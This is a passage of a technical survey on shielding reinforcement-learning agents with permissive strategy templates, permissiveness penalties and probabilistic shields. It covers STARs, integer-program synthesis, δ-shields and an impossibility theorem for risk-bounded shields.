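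An older construction by Joachim Klein, Christel Baier and Sascha Klüppelholz does capture every winning strategy. Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, explain that the construction lists the legal choices after each history and adds a fairness condition on how the controller picks among them. The older templates are more complicated and take longer to compute.

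For some numerical objectives, simple local rules describe every winning strategy. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, study robots whose battery must never run out. Their template sets the minimum battery level for taking each action and contains every winning strategy. This fits the earlier results, because any violation (an empty battery) occurs after finitely many steps. For mean-payoff objectives, their templates contain every winning strategy with finite memory.

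Templates also work in games with chance if the controller has to win with probability one, and Phalakarn and colleagues give algorithms for this case. A lower probability threshold, such as 90%, is harder to express through local rules. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* that the effect of one decision on the overall probability of winning depends on later decisions and on chance.

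### Combining templates

A program combines two templates by merging their sets of unsafe actions, sets of co-live actions and lists of live-groups. Suppose the warehouse robot must also stay out of the store from some point on. The template for this requirement marks "go to store" and "wait" as co-live. Combined with the recharging template, it still leaves the ramp, the gate and "return" available, so the robot can follow both templates.

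Two templates conflict if either of these conditions fails:

- Every state has an action that is neither unsafe nor co-live.
- Wherever a live-group has actions in a state, at least one of them is neither unsafe nor co-live.

If the combined template has no conflict, every strategy that follows it meets both requirements. If it has a conflict in some state, the algorithm also requires the controller to visit that state only finitely often, and recomputes the templates.

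This procedure can miss solutions. In an example by Anand and colleagues, the controller can meet one requirement either by returning to position q again and again or by staying at position p forever. The template for this requirement makes the moves towards q a live-group. A second requirement allows only finitely many visits to q, so its template makes the same moves co-live. The controller could meet both requirements by staying at p, but the first template excludes this. The algorithm therefore finds no winning states, although the controller can win from every state.

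In practice such failures seem to be rare. The researchers tested their program, PeSTel, on more than 1,400 games with randomly generated extra objectives. It timed out on one or two games and found the whole winning region in all the others. When the objectives arrived one at a time, PeSTel took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for GenZiel, an exact algorithm that must start again after each new objective. When all the objectives were known at the start, PeSTel was faster than GenZiel in 93% of the games but slower on average (60 milliseconds compared with 47).

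The same method can handle broken equipment. If an action stops working, the program marks it as unsafe and checks for conflicts. In tests on more than 200 games, most had no conflict even when 30% of the selected moves were faulty.

### STARs: enforcing a template gradually

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) turns templates into post-shields for already trained policies, called Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs). A STAR changes the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions, rather than only allowing or blocking them. The longer the agent neglects a live-group, the more the STAR changes these probabilities.

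The shield keeps two kinds of counter. For each co-live action, it counts how often the agent has taken it. For each live-group, it counts the visits to the group's states since the agent last took one of the group's actions. The designer also sets an enforcement parameter η and a threshold θ, both above zero. If the policy gives action a the probability π(a), the shield first replaces it with

- 0, if a is unsafe;
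- π(a) − η · (number of times the agent has taken a), if a is co-live;
- π(a) + η · (count for the group), if a belongs to a live-group;
- π(a), otherwise.

The shield then sets negative values to 0 and scales the rest to add up to 1. Next, it removes every action whose probability is at most θ and rescales the remaining probabilities.

For example, suppose the warehouse robot is in the hall and has made six visits to the hall or yard since it last took the ramp or the gate. With η = 0.1, the ramp gets a bonus of 0.6. With θ = 0.08, the calculation is:

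| Action in the hall | Policy | With bonus | Scaled | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.406 | 0.433 |
| Corridor | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| Go to yard | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Go to store | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.438 | 0.467 |

One step thus raises the probability of taking the ramp from 5% to 43%. Once the robot takes the ramp, the count returns to 0 and the policy's own probabilities apply again, except those below the threshold.

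The threshold limits how long the robot can avoid the ramp. If the count reaches 78, every other action in the hall falls to 0.08 or less, so the robot has to take the ramp. Anand and colleagues prove that, under any policy, the count for a live-group cannot exceed (1/θ − 1)/η, or 1 if that is larger. Here the limit is 115. A STAR with fixed settings therefore imposes a deadline, like the substitutes in the previous section. Lowering η or θ can make this deadline as late as desired.

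A designer can change η while the robot is running, for instance to send it to the charger more urgently when its battery is low. The shield can also handle new requirements that arrive during operation by combining their templates with the old one. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts a shield by repairing its specification when the environment violates the shield's assumptions, and weakens the goals only if necessary.

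### How close the shielded policy stays to the original

The correctness theorem for STARs holds for any η above zero and any policy that gives every available action a positive probability. From any state in W, the shielded policy meets the requirement in every play if the template treats chance as an opponent, and with probability one if the template comes from the algorithm by Phalakarn and colleagues. The shield requires knowledge of which outcomes are possible, but not of their probabilities or the rewards.

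The other theorems say that the designer can make the shield's effect smaller than any chosen ε > 0 by making η and θ small enough. They need further conditions:

| What changes by less than ε | Condition |
|---|---|
| The drop in probability of any history of a fixed length | The history can continue to a winning play and contains no unsafe action |
| The expected average change in action probabilities over an infinite run | The template has no unsafe or co-live actions |
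| The loss of discounted reward | All states are winning |
| The loss of average reward | All states are winning, each can be reached from every other, and the goal is to visit certain states again and again |

The published version of the first theorem leaves out the condition about unsafe actions and assumes that no history with such an action can continue to a winning play. This is not always true, since the warehouse robot can take the stairs, arrive safely in the hall and recharge forever. The shield reduces the probability of that history to zero, however small η is.

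The results differ for discounted and average reward. Discounting makes late rewards almost worthless, so the shield can leave the early steps nearly unchanged and enforce the requirement later. The robot at the depot, which earns 1 for each round it waits, can get as close as the designer likes to the full discounted reward of 10. This is impossible with average reward, because a robot that always waits averages 1, while one that ever reaches its destination averages 0. The theorem excludes this case because the robot cannot return to the depot from its destination.

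Anand and colleagues note that if every state can be reached from every other, a fixed policy that gives each action a positive probability visits the goal infinitely often with probability one, even without a shield. But the visits may be extremely rare, and the shield lets a designer choose how often they should happen.

The experiments used 383 randomly generated grids, each between 5 and 13 cells wide. A robot first learned to collect as much average reward as possible, and then also had to keep returning to certain goal cells. The rewards were far from these cells in 189 grids and close to them in 194. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. The experiments compared STARs with a simple method that makes the robot's behaviour more random, so that it reaches the goal cells by accident.

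At a similar average reward, the robot with a STAR visited the goal cells much more often. The random method could not raise visits above a very low level. A higher η led to more visits and less reward, and the reward fell more steeply when the rewards were far away. The researchers did not compare STARs with other shields, because the closest existing tools were not available. In a second test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to land safely but not necessarily on the landing pad, and a STAR guided it to the pad.

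### Is this minimal interference?

Anand and colleagues call STARs minimally interfering, although they acknowledge that minimal interference is hard to define for liveness. A safety shield interferes minimally if it changes an action only when every safe shield would have to change it. The part of a STAR that blocks unsafe actions meets this standard, because it blocks exactly the actions that may lead out of W.

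With a liveness objective, there is no particular step at which a shield must intervene, because the agent can put off its task for one more round and still win as long as the play is in W. STARs therefore also change policies that need no correction. For example, if winning with probability one is enough, a robot that takes the ramp with a probability of 5% on every visit to the hall needs no help, but the shield still raises this probability.

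The shield also intervenes unnecessarily when the agent follows a winning strategy that the template omits. A robot that tries the corridor first and always finds it clear recharges on every trip, but the count for the charging group returns to 0 only when the robot takes the ramp or the gate. The count therefore keeps growing, and the shield pushes the robot increasingly hard towards the ramp. The shield also restricts co-live actions more than it needs to. With η = 0.1, it permanently blocks such an action after at most ten uses, even though an eleventh would do no harm.

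The theorems show that the interference can be arbitrarily small under the conditions in the table. It has no minimum, since a designer can always reduce η further. Liveness objectives have no maximally permissive strategy for the same reason.

### When both sides move at once

In all these games the controller and the environment take turns. In a concurrent game they choose at the same time, and the controller may have to randomise to win. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* illustrates this with two robots that move clockwise or anticlockwise around a small grid. One robot has to enter a green cell without the other. The other could always stop it if it chose its direction by a fixed rule, but it eventually succeeds with probability one if it gives both directions a positive probability at each attempt.

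A template's rules must therefore apply to probabilities. An unsafe action must have probability zero, and the resulting safety template is still maximally permissive. The controller's probabilities of taking a co-live action on successive visits to a state must have a finite sum.

The rule for live actions requires the probabilities of progress on each visit to have an infinite sum, because positive probabilities alone do not guarantee progress. If the controller makes progress with probability 1/2 on the first visit, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, the probabilities add up to 1 and there is a 29% chance that it never makes progress. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite and the controller is certain to make progress infinitely often. For each action the opponent could take, the controller's actions that would make progress against it have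 some total probability. The rule uses the smallest of these totals, because the controller does not know what its opponent will do.

So far the method covers safety, visiting a goal infinitely often, and eventually staying in a given set of states, but not parity objectives in general. The researchers implemented it and tested it on 171 games converted from turn-based ones. Their program was often orders of magnitude slower than PeSTel was on the original games. In four of the games they studied conflicts, and adding one more goal to visit infinitely often caused a conflict in at most 36% of cases. Conflicts were more common when an objective required eventually staying in a set of states.

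In the two-robot example, the template also lets a robot learn during play. A robot that always chose each direction with equal probability needed about three steps to succeed. When the opponent favoured one direction, a robot that observed this and adjusted its probabilities needed noticeably fewer steps, while still following the template.

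## Can permissiveness be measured as a number?

A designer can measure permissiveness as a number by assigning a penalty to each action that a multi-strategy blocks. The total penalty makes any two multi-strategies comparable, whereas comparing their sets of behaviours leaves many pairs unranked. For liveness objectives, which usually have no greatest winning strategy, the designer can look for a winning multi-strategy with the lowest penalty instead. But that multi-strategy may rule out harmless behaviour, even in a safety game, and the result depends on the chosen weights.

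### Charging for blocked actions

Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games*, introduced these penalties. Each action in each state has a weight of zero or more. The penalty for a round is the sum of the weights of the actions that the multi-strategy blocks in that round. If pₜ is the penalty in round t of a play, there are three ways to score the whole play:

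- the total, p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + …
- the discounted sum, p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …, for some γ below 1
- the average, (p₀ + … + pₙ₋₁)/n, as n grows

The penalty of a multi-strategy is the highest score among all plays it allows, and one with a lower penalty counts as more permissive. Allowing one more action means that its weight is no longer counted, but it also adds plays, and one of these may have a higher score than any before.

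In an example from the 2009 paper, a controller has to bring a token to a goal. From the start, the token can go left, go right or take a detour that leads back to the start. On the left, the controller must block a losing move, which carries a penalty of 6. On the right, it can block a crossing to the left side, for a penalty of 2. At the start, the penalty is 5 for blocking "left" and 1 for blocking the detour.

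| Allowed at the start | Penalty at the start | Highest later penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Left and right | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| All three once, then left and right | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Forcing the token to the right adds more penalty than it avoids, even though little needs blocking there. The last two rows have the same total penalty, although the third multi-strategy allows every play that the second allows, and more.

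When the objective is to reach a goal and the score is the total penalty, Bouyer and colleagues prove that some best multi-strategy is memoryless and can be found in polynomial time. A position with k moves has 2ᵏ − 1 possible sets of allowed moves, but the program avoids checking them all by sorting the moves by the penalty still to come after each one. If a set already allows a move with a later penalty of 6, adding one with a later penalty of 2 cannot raise the highest later penalty, and it saves the weight of blocking that move. The program therefore compares only k sets: the best move alone, the best two, the best three and so on. It does this first for wins within one step, then within two, up to as many steps as there are positions.

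### Blocking as late as possible

The delivery robot, which may wait at its depot but must eventually drive, shows how delay affects the three scores. Suppose blocking "wait" carries a penalty of 1, and a multi-strategy lets the robot wait n times before blocking "wait".

| Score | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Total | 1 |
| Discounted sum | γⁿ |
| Average until the robot drives | 1/(n + 1) |

Under the total, a best multi-strategy exists only because the score ignores how long the robot may wait, which makes all values of n equally good. Under the other two scores, a larger n is always better, so there is no best multi-strategy. The 2009 paper proves that, in general, a best multi-strategy may not exist for discounted and average penalties. The controller can get close to the lowest possible penalty by following one memoryless multi-strategy for a long time and then switching to a second one that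 leads to the goal.

### Long-run averages for parity objectives

In 2011, Bouyer and colleagues extended the long-run average to parity objectives, where plays never end. A play that violates the objective gets an infinite penalty, so any multi-strategy with a finite penalty wins. They proved that a best multi-strategy exists whenever the controller can win, but it may need infinite memory.

Suppose a robot can keep working or go to its charger, which it must visit again and again. Blocking "keep working" carries a penalty of 2. A multi-strategy lets the robot work freely for k rounds, blocks work in the next round and then spends one round at the charger. The worst-case average penalty per round is 2/(k + 2), which is 0.2 for k = 8 and 0.02 for k = 98. With finite memory, k has an upper limit, so the average stays above zero. A multi-strategy with infinite memory can raise k by 1 after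 each visit. The robot still returns to the charger infinitely often, but the blocked rounds become so rare that the average is 0.

A multi-strategy can therefore have a penalty of 0 and still block actions. This one blocks an action infinitely often if the robot never leaves work by itself. A multi-strategy that blocked nothing would also average 0 for blocking, but it would lose, because the robot could work forever.

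To compute the best average, the 2011 paper turns the problem into a search for an ordinary strategy in a mean-payoff parity game. In such a game the controller must satisfy a parity objective and, subject to that, maximise its average reward. Each of the controller's moves in the original game becomes two moves:

1. The controller picks a non-empty set of moves to allow. Its reward is minus twice the total weight of the moves it leaves out.
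2. The opponent picks one move from the set, and the token makes it.

The factor of two offsets the doubled number of moves, so the controller's average reward in the new game is the negative of the average penalty in the old one.

This game can be exponentially larger than the original, since a state with ten moves has 1,023 possible nonempty sets. A second construction avoids this growth by considering the moves one at a time. The controller allows or blocks each move, and the opponent may mark an allowed move, which replaces any earlier mark. At the end of the list, the marked move is played. Deciding before seeing the whole set doesn't hurt the opponent, because it has an optimal strategy that ranks the moves in each state and always picks the highest-ranked one allowed. It can follow this strategy by comparing each allowed move with the one it has marked.

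Using this smaller game, Bouyer and colleagues prove that deciding whether some multi-strategy has an average penalty of at most x is in both NP and coNP. A "yes" and a "no" therefore each have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For a "no", the proof is a memoryless strategy for the opponent. Once that strategy is fixed, only the controller has choices left, and one-player games like this are easy to solve.

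Their algorithm for computing the best penalty takes time O(nᵈ⁺³ · m · W) for n states, m moves, d priorities and largest weight W. If every weight is 1, the penalty is the average number of blocked moves, and the running time is polynomial for fixed d.

### A safety game where the two notions disagree

The maximally permissive strategy of a safety game may have a poor score. Suppose a robot at a fork can take a cliff path or go to a meadow, and cannot return from either. On the path, it can walk on or step off the edge in every round, and stepping off is fatal. In the meadow, every action is safe. Each action has weight 1.

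The maximally permissive strategy allows both directions at the fork and blocks only the step off the edge. Another winning multi-strategy sends the robot to the meadow and blocks nothing after that.

| Score | Allow both directions | Block the cliff path |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 1 | 0 |
| Total | infinite | 1 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 |

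Three of the four scores rank blocking the path as better, even though the first multi-strategy allows everything the second allows and more. Only heavy discounting reverses the order, because later blocks then count for little. The 2009 paper explains that its measure differs from the older notions because cutting off a branch early may avoid a large penalty later.

The disagreement can affect how much reward a learning agent collects. If the reward lies at the end of the cliff path, an agent can collect it safely under the maximally permissive shield but can never reach it under the shield with the lowest penalty. The guarantee that shielding keeps the best safe policy available depends on the shield allowing every safe behaviour, which a low penalty does not ensure.

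This happens because the score penalizes blocking fatal actions, which no winning multi-strategy could allow. A designer can avoid this by giving weight 0 to every action that the maximally permissive strategy blocks, so that this strategy has penalty 0. If all other weights are positive, any winning multi-strategy that blocks a safe action along one of its own plays has a higher penalty. But this fix requires computing the maximally permissive strategy first, so the score adds nothing in a safety game. The score is more useful for objectives that have no such strategy.

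### Penalties in games with chance

One such class of objectives sets a limit on a probability or an expected cost. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, by Dräger and colleagues, studies these in stochastic games, where a controller, an opponent and chance all influence the play. A multi-strategy is sound if every compliant strategy meets the limit, whatever the opponent does. All strategies in the paper are memoryless, and it combines the weights in two ways:

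- A static penalty adds up the weights of the blocked actions over all states, counting each state once.
- A dynamic penalty is the expected sum of the weights over a run, in the worst case. A block in a state that play rarely reaches adds little.

The paper's running example is a robot that moves between four locations, where a second robot may obstruct it when it moves east. The first robot should arrive after at most 5 moves on average. Going south first takes 3.5 moves and going east first takes 5, so a sound multi-strategy can allow both. The best deterministic multi-strategy blocks a single action, a move north, and has a static penalty of 1. If the limit is 16 moves, the multi-strategy can allow this action too, and the penalty drops to 0.

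With the original limit of 5 moves, a randomised multi-strategy, which draws the set of allowed actions at random each time, lowers the penalty to 0.7. To see why randomising helps, suppose an agent chooses once between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0. The expected reward must be at least 0.5, and blocking the action with reward 0 carries a penalty of 1. A deterministic multi-strategy has to block that action, since the agent might otherwise always choose it. A randomised one can block it with probability 0.5, which keeps the expected reward at 0.5 or more and reduces the penalty to 0.5. Randomising helps multi-strategies because they have to balance the reward against the penalty, but it does not help ordinary strategies in these games.

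With randomisation, there may also be no best multi-strategy. In the depot example, suppose the robot must eventually drive with probability one, and the multi-strategy blocks waiting with probability ε in each round. Any ε above zero meets this requirement, but with ε = 0 the robot could wait forever. The static penalty is ε, so the designer can always make it smaller without reaching zero. Dräger and colleagues use a game of this form to prove that an optimum may not exist for static penalties. The dynamic penalty, by contrast, is 1 for every ε above zero, because a robot that waits whenever it can stays for 1/ε rounds on average and incurs a penalty of ε in each. The paper leaves open whether an optimum always exists for dynamic penalties and randomised multi-strategies.

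The best deterministic multi-strategy always exists, because there are only finitely many memoryless ones, but finding it is NP-hard. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks for a set of items with at least a given value and at most a given weight. Each item becomes a state where blocking one action secures a reward equal to the item's value and incurs a penalty equal to its weight. A multi-strategy that secures enough reward within the penalty limit then solves the knapsack problem. The problem is NP-hard for both static and dynamic penalties, with or without randomisation. The maximally permissive strategy of a safety game is much easier to compute.

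### Finding the best multi-strategy with an integer program

Because the problem is NP-hard, Dräger and colleagues hand it to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which optimise a linear expression over variables of which some must be whole numbers. For deterministic multi-strategies and static penalties, the variable y(s, a) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action a in state s and 0 if it blocks it. The variable x(s) stands for the reward that the controller is sure to get from s. With ψ(s, a) for the weight of an action and b for the required reward, the core of the program is:

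minimise Σ ψ(s, a) · (1 − y(s, a)), subject to

- x(initial state) ≥ b
- at least one y(s, a) = 1 in each controller state s
- x(s) ≤ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) + (1 − y(s, a)) for each action a of the controller

The last constraint keeps x(s) from exceeding the value that each allowed action guarantees. If y(s, a) is 0, action a is blocked and the final term adds 1 to the right-hand side. Because all rewards are rescaled before solving to keep x(s) below 1, the constraint then has no effect, and the blocked action cannot lower x(s). The opponent's states have the same constraint without this term. Further variables rule out false solutions in which play cycles forever without earning any reward.

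The same method does not work directly for randomised multi-strategies, because it would have to multiply two unknowns, a probability and a reward. The researchers therefore allow only probabilities that are multiples of 1/M for a whole number M. They prove that two sets of allowed actions per state are enough, and that a large enough M brings the penalty as close as desired to its lowest possible value.

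They tested the deterministic version on six kinds of system. The table compares the time for finding one ordinary strategy with the time for finding the best multi-strategy, using the faster of their two solvers overall:

| System | States | One strategy | Best multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing services on cloud servers | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.7 s |
| Choosing data sources for a stock-market app | 23,137 | 0.93 s | 47.6 s |
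| Managing a local electricity grid | 62,245 | 5.64 s | 19.4 s |
| Investing in a hostile market | 21,593 | 2.20 s | 209 s |
| Forming teams of agents | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.8 s |
| Reaching agreement in a sensor network | 1,240 | 0.05 s | 1.7 s |

Multi-strategies took between 3 and about 95 times as long. The number of states explains little of this variation, since the largest model was among the quickest. The number of actions in the controller's states matters more, because each action adds an integer variable. The solver finds a series of sound multi-strategies with ever lower penalties, so an engineer can stop it early and use the latest one.

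Randomisation helped in some systems but not in others. In the sensor network, it reduced the static penalty from 2 to 0.38, while in the investment example the penalty stayed at 1. Most of these runs hit a five-minute limit, so better multi-strategies may exist. Larger values of M produced larger programs and sometimes gave worse results within the time limit.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

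All these methods assume that the exact probabilities are known. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) requires only a lower and an upper bound on each probability. Its multi-strategies must meet the requirement for all probabilities within these bounds. The permissiveness score is the number of allowed state-action pairs, weighted equally unless the designer chooses otherwise.

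In one example, a robot can drive fast and reach its goal with an estimated probability of 0.78, or drive at medium speed, which is safer but takes two steps. The true probabilities may differ from the estimates by up to ε. If the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.65 and ε is 0.1, the multi-strategy allows only fast driving, which succeeds with probability 0.68 in the worst case. If ε falls to 0.05, or the required probability falls to 0.6, it allows both speeds. Better knowledge of the system can therefore increase permissiveness even when the requirement stays the same.

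Huynh and colleagues again use a mixed-integer program, and they compare two ways to express the worst case. One lists every extreme combination of probabilities for each action, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of possible successors. The other uses linear-programming duality. It replaces the statement "every combination of probabilities gives at least x" with "there are numbers that satisfy these few inequalities", so the program grows only in proportion to the number of transitions. These are the results for the largest model in each of four groups:

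| System | States | Choices allowed | Time, listing | Time, duality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 640 | 99.3% | 145 s | 4.3 s |
| Vehicle navigation | 567 | 97.5% | 2,565 s | 4,030 s |
| Navigation among obstacles | 113,036 | 74.1% | 3.2 s | 14.8 s |
| Warehouse navigation | 11,012 | 99.98% | 0.7 s | 3.0 s |

The percentages cover only states with at least two available actions. An ordinary policy, which allows one action per state, scores between 24% and 50% on the same models. Duality was faster for the aircraft, where actions have many possible outcomes, and slower elsewhere. Running times for such programs are also unpredictable. A model with 567 states took over 40 minutes, while one with 113,036 states took 3 seconds.

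### Permissiveness against cost

A multi-strategy that keeps more options open may perform worse, which the penalty alone does not show. In *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, Brihaye and Goeminne therefore compute both the penalty and the worst-case cost of reaching the goal. In their example, the winning multi-strategy with the lowest cost has a cost of 6 and a penalty of 12. Allowing one more move, which leads to a detour, reduces the penalty to 2 but raises the cost to 16.

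A designer can rank the two numbers in advance, for example by minimising the cost first and using the penalty only to break ties. Alternatively, a program can compute all pairs in which neither number can improve without making the other worse, and let the designer choose among them. Computing these pairs takes exponential time in general. Deciding whether a multi-strategy can keep both numbers below given limits is PSPACE-complete, while the corresponding question for a ranked pair is in NP. *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games* (Goeminne and Monmege, 2024) uses the same penalties to compare multi-strategies in games where several players each have their own goal.

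### What a score means

Dräger and colleagues warn that the value of a penalty need not have any intuitive meaning. It is used to rank multi-strategies for the same system, and the weights should reflect how important each action is. The penalty is easy to interpret in the investment example, where all weights are 1. It equals 1 because the investor has to buy shares immediately but can then act freely and still expect at least 90% of the highest possible profit. In the electricity grid example, the penalty rises from 52 to 186 when the permitted probability of selfish behaviour falls from 10% to 1%. The stricter rule therefore leaves less freedom, but both numbers are hard to interpret without the list of weights.

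The weights also let a designer who knows which options matter favour them, whereas a definition based on the inclusion of behaviours treats every behaviour alike. For the stock-market app, the researchers gave high weights to the two fastest data sources at each moment and obtained a multi-strategy that always offers at least two sources in case one fails. In the sensor network, they gave higher weights to actions that use less energy.

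But changing only the description of the system can change the score. If a designer adds a ten-value battery level to each state, an action blocked at every level adds to a static penalty ten times instead of once. Splitting "turn left" into slow and fast versions gives the designer two actions to weigh instead of one. Inclusion is less sensitive to such choices, because the battery level by itself does not make any behaviour safe or unsafe.

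Static penalties also cover states that the multi-strategy never reaches. If the cliff path has three cells, allowing it gives a penalty of 3, because the multi-strategy must block the fatal step in each cell. Closing the path at the fork gives a penalty of only 1, because the robot never reaches the cells and the multi-strategy can "allow" the fatal steps there at no risk. The count that Huynh and colleagues maximise is higher when the path is closed, for the same reason. They also point out that several multi-strategies can reach the same highest count, in which case the actions the agent keeps depend on which one the solver picks.

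A high score is therefore weak evidence that a shield suits a particular learner. A multi-strategy that allows 99% of all choices may still block the one action that the best safe policy needs. A designer can protect that action by giving it a large weight, but has no basis for choosing the weight without knowing the reward. Even with a large weight, the solver may still block the action if no other way to meet the requirement has a lower penalty.

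## What happens when a small probability of failure is allowed?

A shield built from the maximally permissive strategy keeps every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged, but it can do both only because no risk of failure is allowed. Many requirements allow failure with probability up to some limit ν. Heck and colleagues prove that some MDPs then have no shield with both properties. In those cases, the designer has to weaken one of the two guarantees or use an agent that plans its risks in advance.

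### Why designers accept some risk

It is sometimes impossible to eliminate all risk, as in the earlier example of a sensor that might fail at any moment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also gives the example of a drone near other aircraft. If the other aircraft might fly very irregularly, the drone cannot rule out a collision, but the risk may be low enough to accept.

In other cases zero risk is attainable but leaves the agent very little freedom. Heck and colleagues tested an agent on a 5-by-3 grid with some slippery cells and a pit to avoid. When the agent ignored safety, it fell into the pit with a probability of 12.5%. A zero-risk shield prevented every fall but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices.

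A limit on risk often needs a time limit as well. If every step carries an unavoidable 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, the probability of failure is about 1% after 100 steps and 63% after 10,000. It approaches 100% as the run continues, so no policy could keep it within a 5% limit over an unlimited run. Designers therefore often count only failures within a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

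### Delta-shields

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that compares each action with the safest one available. Let m(s) be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state s, and m(s, a) the lowest probability it can achieve after taking action a there. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the δ-shield allows a if

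δ · m(s, a) ≤ m(s).

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, it allows any action whose risk is at most twice the lowest achievable. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has something it can do.

Jansen and colleagues tried this in the video game *Pac-Man*, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations and computed the risk of being caught within the next ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the shielded agent won 84% of its 300 training games and the unshielded agent won 4%. With three ghosts, they won 7% and 1%. With four ghosts in a large maze, neither agent won, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from encircling the player. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift had to deliver packages without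 hitting other forklifts. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

### Why a test at each step gives no overall bound

The first example of Heck and colleagues shows what a δ-shield misses. It can be pictured as a truck on a road with three stages. In each of the first two stages, the truck can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of a crash or a detour with no risk. The third stage always has a 10% risk. The total crash probability is 0.1 with two detours, 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 with one shortcut, and 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271 with two. If the limit is 0.2, the truck may take one shortcut but not both.

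At both stages, the lowest achievable risk of a crash is 0.1, and taking the shortcut raises it to 0.19. The δ-shield therefore allows both shortcuts if δ is at most 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and neither if δ is higher. On a longer road with ten optional shortcuts, a shield with δ = 0.5 would allow all of them, and a truck that took them all would crash with probability 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%.

A δ-shield can also be too permissive or too strict at a single step. If the safest action has a risk of 0.2 and another has a risk of 0.28, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, even when the limit is 0.2 and no later action can bring the risk back down. If some action has no risk, m(s) is 0 and the shield blocks every action with any risk, however high the limit is.

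Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a series of bad choices could violate the requirement with high probability. They also considered judging each action by the worst that could follow it. A shield that allows only actions that stay within the limit even in the worst case would be safe, but it may leave the agent with no action. If the truck's limit were 0.15, this shield would block even the first detour, because a shortcut could follow it and raise the risk to 0.19. The truck could still meet the limit by taking both detours.

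Many shields still test each action separately. The article in *Communications of the ACM* recommends allowing an action if the lowest achievable risk afterwards is within the limit. An agent might then exceed the limit by taking a risky action at every step, but according to the article, the alternative of blocking actions because of risks the agent has already survived tends to be conservative and hard to compute. Pranger and Könighofer's software and the adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues also assign a risk to each state-action pair. In Pranger and Könighofer's experiment with slippery tiles next to lava, a few violations still occurred during training with the shield.

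### The impossibility theorem

Adding memory to the shield would solve the truck's problem, since the shield could allow the second shortcut only after a detour. But Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not always enough. Their MDP has five states and can be pictured as a drone's mission. The drone leaves its base, and chance sends it to a left or a right site with probability 0.5 each. At either site it can fly home safely or enter a storm to take measurements, but the storm always destroys it. The probability of losing the drone may be at most 0.5.

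| Policy | Probability of losing the drone | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the storm only at the left site | 0.5 | yes |
| Enter the storm only at the right site | 0.5 | yes |
| Enter the storm at both sites | 1 | no |

In this example, a strongly permissive shield cannot be strongly safe. A strongly permissive shield leaves every safe policy unchanged. The policies in the first two rows are safe, so the shield must let the drone enter the storm at the left site under the first policy and at the right site under the second. Under the policy in the third row, chance sends the drone to one of these sites. The shield then receives the same history and the same choice as under the first policy if the drone went left, or the second if it went right, so it must again let the drone enter the storm. The shield therefore never intervenes, and the drone is certain to be lost.

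The argument works for any limit between 0 and 1 if we change the probabilities of the first step. For a limit of 1%, the drone could reach each site with probability 0.5%, crash on the way with probability 0.5%, and otherwise return home. Entering the storm at one site then gives a total risk of 1%, and entering it at both gives 1.5%.

The theorem covers shields that record the whole history, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. Such a shield has no information about the branch that the drone did not take, so if it allows two policies, it also allows any mixture that follows one of them after some histories and the other after the rest. These mixtures do no harm in a safety game, because every violation occurs within a single history. When the limit on the failure probability is positive, whether a policy exceeds it depends on a sum over many histories,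 each of which may look acceptable by itself.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can still guarantee one of the two properties by making an assumption about the branches it does not observe. The optimistic shield assumes the agent acts as safely as possible there, and the pessimistic shield assumes it acts as dangerously as possible.

Both keep a running total. Let sₖ be the state at step k of the current history and dₖ the agent's choice there, which may be a probability for each action. Let pₖ be the probability of the history up to sₖ under the choices made so far. Let M be the highest possible probability of failure, just as m is the lowest. The two totals are

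- incurred risk = Σ pₖ · (m(sₖ, dₖ) − m(sₖ))
- incurred safety = Σ pₖ · (M(sₖ) − M(sₖ, dₖ))

The optimistic shield allows a choice while the incurred risk is at most ν − m(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. The pessimistic shield allows a choice once the incurred safety is at least M(s₀) − ν. Otherwise, each shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

Suppose the truck, with a limit of 0.2, takes the first shortcut with probability 0.5 and the detour with probability 0.5. Heck and colleagues compute these values:

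| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the choice | 0.1 | 0.271 |
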